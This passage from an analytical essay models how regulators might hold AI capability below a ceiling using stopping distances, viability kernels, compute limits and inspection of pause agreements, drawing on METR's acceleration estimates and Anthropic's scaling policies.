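None of these errors affects the short proof based on Osgood's condition. If σ has an upper bound that does not depend on capability, and Φ satisfies the condition, then finite power and bandwidth prevent capability from becoming infinite in finite time. But the proof does not show that capability stays below any particular level.

Anbar Jafari and colleagues say in their introduction that the paper contributes barrier certificates that keep capability at or below a chosen level, and in their conclusion that they constructed certificates that exclude a blow-up. But in the section on control, the designs are "omitted here for brevity". The theorem in that section is about blow-up, apart from a final remark that I stays bounded whenever its speed has a finite upper limit. That remark is false, because growth at a constant speed eventually passes any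 ceiling.

The boundary test requires an available input that stops growth at the ceiling. In the paper's model, I′ is the product of Φ(I) and Ψ, and Φ(I) is positive, so growth stops only when Ψ is zero. Under a constant power limit, some improvement work can continue, and the theorem then allows capability to keep rising.

In *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, Burtsev (2026) ties capability to hardware more directly. In his model, developers can deploy an AI system only if they have the compute it needs, and more capable systems need more. He considers two thresholds: artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning broad competence across many tasks, and artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning much higher performance on the same tasks. He assumes, purely for illustration, that ASI needs 100 times as much compute as AGI.

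If developers have twice the compute needed for AGI and can never get more, they cannot deploy ASI, which requires 50 times what they have. This ceiling lasts only as long as the compute requirement stays the same, and Burtsev points out that better algorithms can reduce that requirement. If they reduced it sixfold a year, the shortfall would disappear in about 2.2 years. The ceiling also applies only to deployment. In Burtsev's model, a shortage of hardware does not by itself weaken the feedback by which AI improves AI research.

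The theorem permits growth faster than any exponential, as the table for a rising σ shows, provided that capability remains finite at every date. A later survey of 1,250 papers, *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), overstates what the theorem rules out. It cites the theorem in support of the view that compute and physical constraints "may prevent super-exponential trajectories", but does not discuss σ.

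The same inequality gives a ceiling if the total of φ over time is limited, as well as its value at each moment. With Φ(I) = I, capability never exceeds a level M if the integral of φ over all future time is at most ln(M/I(0)). To guarantee that capability rises no more than tenfold, the total must not exceed 2.3. At a constant 0.5 per year, φ would reach this limit in 4.6 years, and the inequality would guarantee the ceiling only until then. A permanent guarantee would require φ to fall towards zero fast enough to keep the total within 2.3. Because φ includes σ as well as the hardware, the regulator would have to cut computing power faster than algorithms improved.

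## How early a limit must tighten to hold a capability ceiling

A limit on computing power may take months or years to stop capability growth. The stopping distance is the capability gained between the decision to tighten the limit and the end of growth. To hold a ceiling, a regulator has to act while capability is at least that far below it.

### The stopping distance

Let c be capability, v its growth rate and C the ceiling. Suppose the tightest available limits can reduce v by at most b per year each year, until growth stops:

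c′ = v and v′ = −u, with u ≤ b and v ≥ 0

Under the tightest limits, growth takes v/b years to stop. Its average rate over that time is v/2, so capability rises by v²/(2b). The viability kernel is therefore the set where

c + v²/(2b) ≤ C

This is the braking car's formula again, with C − c in place of the distance from the wall. If a decision takes a time d to have any effect, and growth continues at the rate v until then, the condition becomes

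c + vd + v²/(2b) ≤ C

As an example on the ECI scale, suppose the ceiling is 200, which is 26 points above the record of 174. The trend is 14 points a year. Suppose also that the braking rate b is 14 points a year per year, so the tightest limits would take one year to stop growth at the present trend. The record and the trend are real, but the ceiling and the braking rate are invented.

| Growth rate (points a year) | Stopping distance if limits act at once | Stopping distance with a six-month delay |
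|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1.75 | 5.25 |
| 14 | 7 | 14 |
| 21 | 15.75 | 26.25 |
| 28 | 28 | 42 |

At 14 points a year, if limits took effect immediately, a regulator could wait until the record reached 193, about 16 months from now. With a six-month delay, the regulator would have to decide at 186, in about ten months. At 28 points a year, it is already too late, even without a delay. Capability would pass 200 after about 18 months of full braking and level off at 202.

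Doubling the growth rate doubles the points lost to delay but quadruples the points lost to braking. Growth that speeds up during the delay adds to both losses. If the rate rose from 14 to 21 points a year over the six-month delay, capability would gain 8.75 points before the limits took effect and another 15.75 while they slowed growth. The total of 24.5 points would use up nearly all the remaining room below the ceiling.

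The condition can also be written as a speed limit, v ≤ √(2b(C − c)). With these numbers, the highest safe growth rate is 27 points a year at a score of 174, 14 at 193 and about 5 at 199. *Is Your Safe Controller Actually Safe?* (2026) gives a speed limit of the same form for a machine approaching a boundary. A law that capped capability would likewise need a growth limit that tightened as capability approached the cap.

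Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, also recommend limiting speed, but for a different reason. In their model, society learns about a technology's dangers both by using more of it and by waiting, and nobody can undo an expansion. The regulator caps how far a firm may expand by each date and revises the cap as evidence arrives. They prove that this policy gives the best worst-case result when the regulator doesn't know what the firm has privately learned or exactly how far the firm's interests differ from society's. Their firm chooses the level of technology directly and can hold it steady from one period to the next, so its stopping distance is zero. If AI development has momentum, such a cap would have to slow growth well before the date when growth is meant to level off.

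More complicated growth laws may have no simple formula for the stopping distance, but a regulator could still estimate it by simulation. In *Backup Control Barrier Functions*, Chen, Jankovic and colleagues (2021) fix one emergency policy in advance, such as full braking, and simulate where it would take the system from its present state. If the simulated path respects the constraints and ends somewhere already known to be safe, the present state is safe too. The method doesn't need a grid of possible states, but it may miss some safe states because a different emergency policy might work where the chosen one fails. For AI, the emergency policy could be a written plan for cutting research compute, and the known safe state would be one in which growth had stopped.

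### Growth that continues under the tightest limit

That safe state may not exist. Let s be the uncontrolled growth, the rate that remains when every available limit is at its tightest. If s is positive, the viability kernel is empty, as in the toy model without speed 0, and only an exit time remains. When capability is still below the ceiling at the end of braking, the exit time is

τ = (v − s)/b + [C − c − (v² − s²)/(2b)]/s

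The first term is the time growth takes to slow from v to s. The second is the time capability then takes to cover the remaining distance at rate s.

Suppose s is 5 points a year in the ECI illustration. Braking takes about eight months and uses 6.1 of the 26 points. Growth through the other 19.9 points takes four years at the slower rate, so capability reaches the ceiling after about 4.6 years, compared with 1.9 years without braking. If braking starts six months later, capability reaches the ceiling after 3.7 years, almost eleven months sooner.

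The exit time depends heavily on s, falling from 20 years when s is 1 point a year to two and a half when s is 10. Doubling the braking strength b from 14 to 28 adds less than four months to the 4.6-year exit time, while reducing s from 5 to 4 adds a full year. A regulator would therefore gain more from finding ways to restrict the remaining sources of growth, such as algorithmic progress that needs little compute, than from making existing limits act faster.

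Suppose instead that the tightest limits reduce v in proportion to its current value, v′ = −kv. Growth never quite stops, but the remaining gain is only v/k, so the kernel is the set where c + v/k ≤ C. If growth halves every six months, k is about 1.39 per year, and capability rises by about 10 points from a starting rate of 14 points per year, or about 20 from a starting rate of 28. Both fit within the 26 points available. The kernel is empty only if the remaining gain is unbounded, as it is when growth cannot fall below some positive rate. A regulator would therefore need to know how growth slows under a limit, as well as how quickly.

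### When capability speeds up research

These formulas treat the growth rate as something that limits push down and nothing pushes up. The feedback from capability to research pushes it up. The economist Li Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, includes this feedback in a model of the period between two milestones. At the first, F = 0, AI automates the engineering work of machine learning. At the second, F = 1, it surpasses human scientists in every field. Between them, capability follows

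F′ = θe^(ρF)x^ε

where x is the compute used for capability research, measured here as a fraction of all the developer's compute at the start. The research elasticity ε is 1/2, so four times the compute makes research twice as fast. The factor e^(ρF) is the feedback. With ρ = ln 10, the same compute produces progress ten times as fast at the second milestone as at the first.

If x stays constant, dividing by e^(ρF) and integrating from the first milestone gives

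(1 − e^(−ρF))/ρ = θx^ε t

Setting F = 1 gives the time to the second milestone:

T = (1 − e^(−ρ))/(ρθx^ε)

Gan's value for θ is 0.017463 per month, which makes T about 22.4/√x months. If research uses half the initial compute, T is 31.7 months. Cutting research compute to a quarter of that amount doubles T to 63.3 months. Gan does not use the equation beyond F = 1, but if it were extended there, capability would become infinite after 24.9/√x months. Using less compute would delay this, but it would still happen in finite time with any positive amount.

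F stays constant only when x = 0. Progress in this model responds immediately to research compute, so F stops rising as soon as research stops. If a regulator can stop research completely, every state up to the ceiling is in the viability kernel. If some research always continues, however little, the kernel is empty. Even keeping the pace of progress constant requires cutting research compute a hundredfold as F rises from 0 to 1, to cancel a tenfold gain in productivity.

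A rule on compute shares would be much weaker than a rule on amounts. Gan assumes that total compute doubles every six months, so a fixed share buys more research each month. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, a companion paper about competing developers, calculates that halving the research share from 50 to 25 per cent delays the second milestone only from 18 months to 22.1. The same formulas give these times, in months:

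| Research compute | As a fixed amount (percentage of initial compute) | As a fixed share of growing compute |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 31.7 | 18 |
| 25% | 44.8 | 22.1 |
| 12.5% | 63.3 | 26.6 |
| 0.5% | 317 | 51 |
| 0 | never arrives | never arrives |

A hundredfold cut, from 50 to 0.5 per cent, gains almost 24 years if it applies to the amount and less than three years if it applies to the share.

Because of feedback, capability rises more during a delay near the ceiling than during the same delay earlier. Suppose research compute stays at half the initial total, and three months pass between a decision to stop and the actual stop. If the decision comes at F = 0, capability rises to 0.04. To stop by F = 1, the decision has to come by F = 0.73, because capability rises by 0.27 in those three months. Multiplying the growth rate at F = 0.73 by the delay would give a margin of only 0.20, which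 is too small because growth accelerates during the wait. If compute is growing as well, capability rises by about half the scale in the last three months, so a regulator would have to decide at roughly the halfway point.

### Pausing while compute keeps growing

Companies can keep installing chips while research is paused. If developers paused at F = 1/2 for a year and then returned to their former research share, they would have four times as much compute and make progress twice as fast. The second half of the scale would take about a month and a half instead of three months. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) calculates how much tighter the limit must be after a pause. If developers waited a year at the start and then used one eighth of their compute for research instead of half, they would follow exactly the original path, one year late.

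*Agreements Have a Clock* applies this to two countries that agree to pause. Most of its calibration comes from the worked example in *How to pace the US frontier*, where the two milestones are 18 months apart at full speed. The follower is six months behind the leader and would need 12 months to catch up if the leader stopped. It advances through its own research and by absorbing the leader's discoveries. To match the assumed lag and catch-up time, Gan sets absorption to close 10.6 per cent of the capability gap each month. Absorption then accounts for 81 per cent of the follower's initial progress.

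Suppose both countries stop capability research and the follower later resumes in secret. The capability gap stays the same during the pause, but the follower gains more chips to close it. It would catch up in 12 months if it resumed on the first day of the pause, 8.6 months if it resumed after a year, and 5.7 months if it resumed after two years. An inspector who monitored only capability would see no change over those two years, even though the time left to respond had fallen by more than half.

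Gan then asks how long both countries would want to keep such an agreement. Each gets a payoff of 2.5 from cooperating, 1 from an open race and 3.2 from cheating successfully. Inspectors discover cheating at an average rate of m times a month, and a discovery within the response time w turns the cheater's payoff into that of a race. Cheating doesn't pay if

mw ≥ ln((3.2 − 1)/(2.5 − 1)) ≈ 0.383

A shorter response time therefore requires more intensive inspection. But each country gains only 1.5 from cooperating, and inspection at intensity m costs it 27m, so neither will accept an m above 1.5/27, or about 0.056. Inspection within that limit is intensive enough only while the response time is at least 6.9 months. The response time falls below that after 18.9 months, and the agreement is then no longer worth its cost.

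Halving the cost of inspection extends that date to month 31.8, and doubling it prevents an agreement from the start. If the countries also commit to equal safety research, cooperation becomes safer and lasts until month 25.5. Reaction delays have a large effect here too. If the leader needs one month to restart its own programme after discovering a violation, the agreement lasts until month 14.8. If it needs two months, the agreement lasts until month 10.9.

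The exact dates deserve little weight. Gan chose the payoffs and inspection costs for illustration, and an agreement is workable only from about month 6 to month 10 if the assumed risks of catastrophe are replaced with those the model produces. The model also assumes that overtaking a paused leader is decisive, but in the calibration a follower that cheats from the start still reaches the second milestone after the leader, which restarts at month 36 and reaches it less than four months later. The shrinking response time is a firmer result. Gan proves that it falls towards zero under any continuous, positive feedback from capability to research, provided that the follower's compute keeps growing. A long pause would therefore need limits on compute growth, or a response that became faster each year.

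The companion paper on risk ceilings limits danger instead of capability. It measures danger as a hazard, the monthly rate at which humans might irreversibly lose control of AI, which rises with capability and falls as safety research accumulates. In the paper's scenario, the limit for the whole industry is 4.9 per cent a month, and development at full speed exceeds it after 13.1 months. Without protection, the final model's hazard would be 57 times the limit, so safety research would have to halve it almost six times. That would take at least 17.2 months with all compute devoted to safety.

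The scenario also requires that no milestone arrive more than a year late, which leaves 30 months in total. If safety research is less than 57 per cent as productive as assumed, no policy can meet both requirements. One policy devotes the first year entirely to safety, then repeats the original path while putting all spare compute into safety research. It succeeds if productivity is at least 69 per cent of the assumed value. Gan calls a promise a guarantee only if it holds at every productivity that the regulator cannot rule out. Nobody has measured productivity in these units, so whether there is a guarantee depends on the lowest value the regulator considers plausible.

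Under a limit on danger, a late pause can increase the total risk, because a model that is already dangerous stays dangerous during the pause. With the usual amount of safety research, this happens if the pause begins after month 15.9. A late pause doesn't have this problem under a capability ceiling, because it still prevents further gains.

### Margins between tests

A regulator who tests capability only from time to time needs additional room. Between tests a time Δ apart, capability can rise by vΔ, where v is the highest growth rate possible in that interval. With a reaction delay d, it is safe to wait for the next test only if

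c + vΔ + vd + v²/(2b) ≤ C

*Viability-Preserving Passive Torque Control* (2025) uses the same idea for robot arms. A controller that makes decisions at fixed intervals has to choose a movement from which the arm can still stop in time at the next decision.

Returning to the ECI illustration, with tests every three months and a six-month delay, the margins in points are:

| | Growth of 14 a year | Growth of 28 a year |
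|---|---|---|
| Braking | 7 | 28 |
| Reaction delay | 7 | 14 |
| Time between tests | 3.5 | 7 |
| Total | 17.5 | 49 |
| Highest score at which waiting is safe | 182.5 | 151 |

At the present trend, capability would reach 182.5 in about seven months. The margin must also cover measurement error, so if the true score could be one point higher than the measured one, the threshold falls to 181.5.

Tests can also be scheduled by progress instead of by date. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023) required tests for dangerous capabilities after every fourfold increase in effective compute, including during training. The company aimed for the tests to trigger a response at one-sixth of the effective compute at which it expected real danger. A model just short of the trigger at one test could grow fourfold before the next and still be below the danger level by a factor of 1.5. That margin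 let training continue while staff ran the tests. For example, if a training run takes 30 days to go from one unit of effective compute to four, it will reach six units 20 days later at the same pace, so staff have 20 days to finish the tests.

When the interval is defined this way, faster growth brings the next test forward, so the margin need not increase. But better fine-tuning and tools can make a model more capable without a new training run, so the policy also required tests every three months. If a model triggered the response and the necessary safeguards were not ready, Anthropic would pause the model's training. A developer can stop its own training run almost immediately, so the buffer included little room for stopping. The buffer could not cover progress at other companies, and Anthropic acknowledged that nobody could establish a true upper bound on what a model can do.

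Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) kept the fourfold interval but extended the calendar interval to six months' worth of improvements in fine-tuning and related methods. The company had found that quarterly deadlines led teams to test more often but less thoroughly. The policy also replaced the sixfold buffer with informal estimates of how further progress would affect the results. According to the change log in the 2026 version, the science of evaluation was "not currently mature enough to make confident predictions" about how large the buffer should be.

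Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, and the version in force since July contains no test interval based on compute. The company publishes a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. If it finds that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds, it produces a separate analysis within 30 days. At 14 ECI points a year, capability rises by 3.5 to 7 points between regular reports and by just over one point in 30 days. The company also no longer promises to meet the safety standards it recommends for the whole industry regardless of what competitors do.

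## Whether the dynamics are known well enough

All the stopping distances and exit times above depend on an assumed growth law f. If the real law is different, a state inside the computed kernel may lie outside the real one, and the calculation will not show this.

A partial remedy is to work with a band of possible laws. Let f̂ be the estimated law, and suppose its error never exceeds ε:

x′ = f̂(x, u) + w, with |w| ≤ ε

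Treating the error w as an opponent's move gives a robust kernel that is valid for every law in the band. A wider band can shrink this kernel but never enlarge it, because the opponent gains moves and loses none. For a capability ceiling, only the upper edge of the band matters, so a regulator who wants a guarantee needs the highest growth rate that nobody can rule out, rather than the most likely rate that a forecaster would want.

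### How a wider band shrinks the kernel

Take the invented braking example again, with a ceiling of 200 on the ECI, growth of 14 points a year, and limits that reduce the growth rate by 14 points a year per year. Suppose now that AI's help with research pushes the growth rate back up by an unknown amount g, which could be anything from 0 to G:

v′ = −14 + g

In the worst case g equals G throughout, and the stopping distance is v²/(2(14 − G)).

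| G (points a year per year) | Worst-case stopping distance | Highest safe score at 14 points a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 193 |
| 3.5 | 9.3 | 190.7 |
| 7 | 14 | 186 |
| 10.5 | 28 | 172 |
| 14 | unlimited | none |

The current record of 174 drops out of the kernel when G reaches about 10. At 14, only states with no growth remain, and above 14 the kernel is empty. The kernel shrinks because nobody can prove that the real value of g is zero, although it might be zero in every row. A value of 14 is not far-fetched, since without limits it would raise growth from 14 to 28 points a year over twelve months.

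When growth can't be fully controlled, even slight uncertainty about its rate empties the viability kernel. If capability might still grow by 0.1 points a year under the tightest limits, no starting point is guaranteed to stay within the constraints forever, and we can calculate only the time until exit, which is about 191 years.

The uncertainty band also has to contain the true dynamics. A kernel computed from a 95 per cent confidence interval gives at most 95 per cent confidence, and using the same model every year doesn't average out the risk, because if the model is wrong, it is wrong every year.

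### How fast algorithms improve

Ho and colleagues estimated a sixfold annual improvement, and *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects other estimates that range from 1.5-fold to tenfold a year. They differ partly because some cover only pretraining, while others include everything developers do to a model. For example, the compute needed to reach the pretraining loss of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, fell 700-fold in seven years, or about 2.5-fold a year, but that figure leaves out gains from later training.

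These differences matter a great deal if the only limit is on the size of a training run:

| Annual improvement | What the estimate covers | Time until 10²⁵ operations achieve what 10²⁶ do now | Effective size of a fixed run after three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | pretraining, small models | 5.7 years | 3.4 times |
| 2.5-fold | pretraining, frontier models | 2.5 years | 16 times |
| 3.5-fold | all of training | 1.8 years | 43 times |
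| 6-fold | overall capability | 1.3 years | 216 times |
| 10-fold | all of training | 1 year | 1,000 times |

To guarantee that effective compute stays constant, a regulator would have to plan for the last row and cut the cap on training compute tenfold every year. That might be far too strict. The first two rows come from the same work, which found faster progress at larger scale, so the cap might itself slow algorithmic progress. But a regulator who needs a guarantee can't count on that slowdown until someone has shown how large it would be.

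Anthropic has since given reasons to take the higher estimates seriously. Kaplan writes that algorithmic progress has been the main source of growth in model capabilities in recent years. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, added that people tend to overestimate the compute behind the company's models. According to 机器之心, he said that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and often far fewer.

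If outsiders overestimated how much compute a model took, they probably underestimated how efficient its algorithms were. Suppose analysts thought a model took 5 × 10²⁶ operations when it really took 10²⁶, so its algorithms were five times as efficient as they believed. If that error built up over two years, the true annual improvement was √5, or about 2.2, times their estimate, and an estimated sixfold improvement per year would really be about thirteenfold. If they had already overestimated compute by the same factor two years earlier, their growth rate would still be right. Cunningham and colleagues list uncertain compute figures for models since 2024 as the main weakness in the existing estimates.

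In *backslashN's Shortform*, LessWrong commenter backslashN (2026) draws a pessimistic conclusion about international agreements that rely on monitoring large clusters of chips. Plan A, one such proposal, assumed that researchers could safely publish better algorithms because inspectors would monitor every cluster large enough to use them. In a reply, Vladimir Nesov points out that McCandlish said "most", so the strongest models may well have used more than 10²⁶ operations.

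Nesov is right that the statement is compatible with a few very large runs, but a cap of 10²⁶ operations per run would not have affected most of the year's Claude releases, including some that set records. A guarantee based on training compute alone therefore doesn't limit the main source of recent progress. It would also need a bound on how fast algorithms can improve, and the obvious way to get one is to limit algorithms research.

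### Whether labour can replace compute in research

Kaplan still considers compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research. How much a cap on research compute would slow progress depends on whether more or better thinking can make up for fewer experiments.

Economists often describe this with a production function that has a constant elasticity of substitution. Let X be research compute and L research labour, including the work of AI systems. Research effort R is then

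R = [aXʳ + (1 − a)Lʳ]^(1/r), with r = 1 − 1/η

Here a is the weight on compute and η is the elasticity of substitution. If η is above 1, the inputs are substitutes, and more of one can make up for less of the other. If η is below 1, they are complements, and the scarcer input limits research. At η = 1 the formula becomes R = XᵃL^(1−a), the Cobb-Douglas function. Gan's research elasticity of one half corresponds to this case with equal weights.

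In the following table, X, L and R all start at 1, with equal weights. In the middle columns, labour grows while compute stays fixed. In the last column, research compute is removed while labour stays at 1.

| η | R with 10 times the labour | R with 100 times the labour | R with unlimited labour | R with no research compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 2.9 | 7.5 | 512 | 0 |
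| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | unlimited | 0 |
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | unlimited | 0.25 |

With strong complements (η = 0.5), a million AI researchers on a fixed stock of chips could at most double the pace of research. Weak complements offer little protection, since at η = 0.9 the pace could increase up to 512-fold. The last column matters even more for a viability kernel, because if compute and labour are substitutes, research continues at a quarter of its former speed after the regulator has removed all the research compute. This uncontrolled growth can empty the kernel. The elasticity therefore affects whether a permanent guarantee exists, as well as how much room it needs.

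Nobody has a firm estimate of the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute. Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate it from changes in the two inputs' relative prices, using data on leading AI companies. They found that the inputs were substitutes in one version of their model but complements in another, which accounted for the growing size of frontier experiments. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which Whitfill and Wu wrote with others, calls those findings inconclusive.

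Cunningham and colleagues doubt that anyone knows the right shape of the function, because it depends on poorly understood differences between human and AI researchers. They would rather measure directly how much research effort rises when AI becomes slightly more capable. That would show whether progress is accelerating today. But computing a kernel requires the same quantity at every capability between today's level and the ceiling, and only some kind of model can provide that in advance.

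### A bound on pace is not a bound on level

Suppose compute and labour turn out to be strong complements, so that a cap on research compute really does fix research effort. Algorithms would still improve. A standard model of innovation, due to the economist Charles Jones, is

A′ = R × A^(1−β)

where A is algorithmic efficiency and β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as A rises. If effort had been growing at a steady logarithmic rate g_R and efficiency at g_A, then freezing R gives

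A(t) = (1 + g_R t)^(g_A/g_R)

with A = 1 at the start. For an illustration, let effort have tripled every year, roughly in line with the growth in staff and chips that Cunningham and colleagues report, and let efficiency have grown sixfold.

| Years after the freeze | Efficiency with effort frozen | Efficiency if the old trend continued |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.3 | 6 |
| 2 | 6.7 | 36 |
| 5 | 21 | 7,800 |
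| 10 | 57 | 60 million |

The freeze is very effective in this model, but A has no upper limit. If AI labour doubled research effort, A would reach each value in the middle column in half the time. If a growth law like this were known to be right, a regulator could base a ten-year guarantee on it, but not a permanent ceiling.

To derive a permanent ceiling, someone would need reasons to think that particular improvements run out. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* gives some. If chips already do useful work half the time, better software can at most double that. Or suppose training consists of two necessary processes that use equal amounts of compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if that process needed no compute at all, total efficiency would only double. Growth could then spurt and stall. A ceiling would require such a limit for every part of AI development, including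 parts that nobody has invented yet.

### Evidence that the law is changing

A law fitted to past data is useful only if the system keeps following it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic's progress had probably departed from its earlier path, and that the company was likely improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff examined Anthropic's internal data for eleven weeks, and they interviewed about fifteen employees.

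Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's version of the ECI have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, but warned that progress on messier tasks might not have sped up as much.

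To see what this range does to a kernel, apply it to growth of 14 points a year, with the same invented ceiling and brakes and no other uncertainty. (Anthropic's own earlier rate may have been different.)

| Speed-up | Origin of the figure | Growth (points a year) | Stopping distance | Highest safe score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | lowest alternative analysis | 15.4 | 8.5 | 191.5 |
| 1.4 | all developers | 19.6 | 13.7 | 186.3 |
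| 1.9 | main estimate | 26.6 | 25.3 | 174.7 |
| 2.8 | top of the confidence interval | 39.2 | 54.9 | 145.1 |

A score of 174 is inside the viability kernel by less than one point under the main estimate. Under the top of the interval, which comes from the same measurements, braking would have had to start by the time the record score reached 145.

The public cannot narrow the range, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The company said it wanted to protect information that could help other developers speed up. According to Bot Mutiny, the redactions covered key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. These are nearly everything an analyst would need to bound f. METR's access was also limited, and it could not freely use Anthropic's systems or unreleased models (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding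 Up the Teams Building AI*).

A small difference in the estimate can matter a lot when a policy depends on a threshold. Anthropic's current safety policy treats AI doubling the pace of progress as a warning sign. In August, its public risk report estimated that AI sped up its research by less than a factor of two. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version gave this estimate with less confidence, and that METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of its leading indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. An interval of 1.5 to 2.8 includes values on both sides of the threshold, so it can't show whether they had.

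The acceleration is also evidence about substitution. Cotra (2026) reasons in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if better algorithms caused the whole doubling, algorithmic progress must have become two to three times as fast, since training compute supplies the rest of the growth. Under a Cobb-Douglas function with equal weights, research labour must then have sped up by the square of that, or four to nine times. She raises this to about ten times because easy discoveries run out sooner when research is faster. Anthropic staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve times.

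The required speed-up in labour depends on the elasticity η. To make research 2.5 times as fast while research compute stays on its old path, labour has to speed up 4.7-fold if η is 2 and 6.25-fold if η is 1. If η is 0.5 and labour and compute have equal weights, no speed-up is enough. METR's finding is therefore some evidence against the strong complementarity that would make a cap on research compute most effective. It isn't conclusive, because with a weight of one quarter on compute, a fivefold speed-up would be enough even at η = 0.5. Kwa (2026) uses the amount of code to address the same question. Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024, and every economic model he tried implied that researchers had sped up more than twofold. He assumes that the new code is as good as the old, and some of his colleagues at METR disagree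 with his conclusions.

The division of research work between people and AI is also changing. Anthropic estimates, from ratings by its own models, that Claude led under 1 per cent of the company's AI research and development in February 2026 and 26 per cent in August, under human supervision. A straight line through those two points reaches 51 per cent by February 2027, while an S-shaped curve, which often describes the spread of a technology, reaches about 92 per cent. Both curves fit the estimates so far, but their forecasts for six months later differ by about 41 percentage points.

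Cunningham and colleagues estimate when this feedback would sustain an acceleration without growth in people or compute. By their rough calculation, each additional ECI point would have to raise research productivity by at least 15 per cent. Since the launch of coding agents, the figure has been about 9 per cent. Over 14 points, 9 per cent multiplies productivity by 3.3 and 15 per cent by 7.1. They conclude that AI progress has not yet passed the threshold, but that the gain per point has been rising, so a law based on today's value would soon be out of date.

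This would not be the first break in the trend. Epoch AI found that the best ECI score began rising nearly twice as fast in April 2024, about when reasoning models arrived. Epoch AI also fitted several curves to each of four measures of capability and checked how well each curve predicted data it had not been fitted to. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. *METR Time Horizons* estimated that time horizons were growing about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024, and predicted that this growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027 as reinforcement learning took up a larger share of compute spending. The ECI has shown no such slowdown, though it is a different measure.

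### Short horizons and frequent updates

The theory could still be used over short periods, which doesn't require knowing the growth law for all time. A regulator could compute a kernel for the next six months using a generous band, then estimate the band again before the six months are up. Weather forecasters do well with a similar approach.

The first step is sound. Even at 39.2 points a year, the top of METR's interval in the table above, capability would rise by only 19.6 points in six months, from 174 to 193.6. It is therefore guaranteed to stay below 200 over that period, provided growth doesn't exceed that rate.

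At the renewal, capability is at 193.6 and growing by 39.2 points a year. The stopping distance is still 54.9 points, so no limits could then keep capability below the ceiling. A series of short guarantees can each be true while the system moves into a state where the next one is impossible. To prevent this, the regulator has to keep the same kind of margin as between tests, which is six months of growth plus the stopping distance. The 26 points available are enough when growth is 14 points a year, but at 26.6 points a year the margin needed is 38.6 points. The regulator no longer needs a long-run law for ordinary growth, but still needs one for growth under the tightest limits.

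It is hard to choose bands that are generous enough. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) recalls that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. A kernel built on the upper figure would have let a regulator wait until the score reached 188. With the factor of 1.9 that METR later estimated, the limit is below 175. Greenblatt was offering a forecast, not a safety margin, but a cautious analyst who doubled the expected gain from 30% to 60% would still have fallen short. The estimates also changed within about six weeks. Mowshowitz lists at least 1.5 in the documentation for Claude Opus 5.5, about 1.7 in that for a later Haiku model, and then 1.9.

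Another forecast went out of date even faster. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), Cotra recounts predicting in January 2026 that the longest time horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with an 80 per cent chance that it would be under 40. By early March she thought this forecast much too low, because a new model had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, up from five, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Re-estimation doesn't help much when the true horizon could still be well below the old forecast or well above it.

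Updating the growth estimate more quickly also widens the band. Individual ECI records scatter by about 3 points around the trend. If developers set a record every two months, the margin of error on the growth rate is about 16 points a year after six months of data, 7 after one year and 3 after two. For an estimated rate of 14, the upper edges are 30, 21 and 17 points a year, and the stopping distances are about 32, 15 and 10 points. A regulator who relied on six months of data would have to conclude that it was already too late to hold a ceiling of 200. A regulator who used two years of data would find comfortable room to stop below the ceiling, but some of that data would predate the latest acceleration, which METR dates to October 2025 and described publicly thirteen months later.

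More frequent measurements from inside companies would ease this conflict. Cunningham and colleagues ask developers to report how fast algorithmic efficiency is growing, how they divide research spending between people and different uses of compute, and what share of technical advances AI produces. In their survey, Chen and colleagues identify measurement good enough for governance as the field's most neglected area. An inspector with confidential access could probably work with a much narrower band than the public can.

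But even close observation of normal operation reveals little about how growth responds to a tight limit, because no developer has been under one, so someone would have to try it. If companies halved their research compute for three months, research would slow by 29 per cent, assuming a Cobb-Douglas function with equal weights. Even if capability growth slowed by the same proportion, the ECI would end up only about one point lower than otherwise. That is a third of the normal scatter, too small to detect from the public index. Researchers would have to use measures that respond faster, such as pretraining loss or the rate at which staff find improvements, and run the trial long enough to see whether the slowdown lasted. Without such trials, the two quantities that a kernel for AI capability depends on, the braking rate and the uncontrolled growth, remain guesses.

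## Whether the inputs can be controlled

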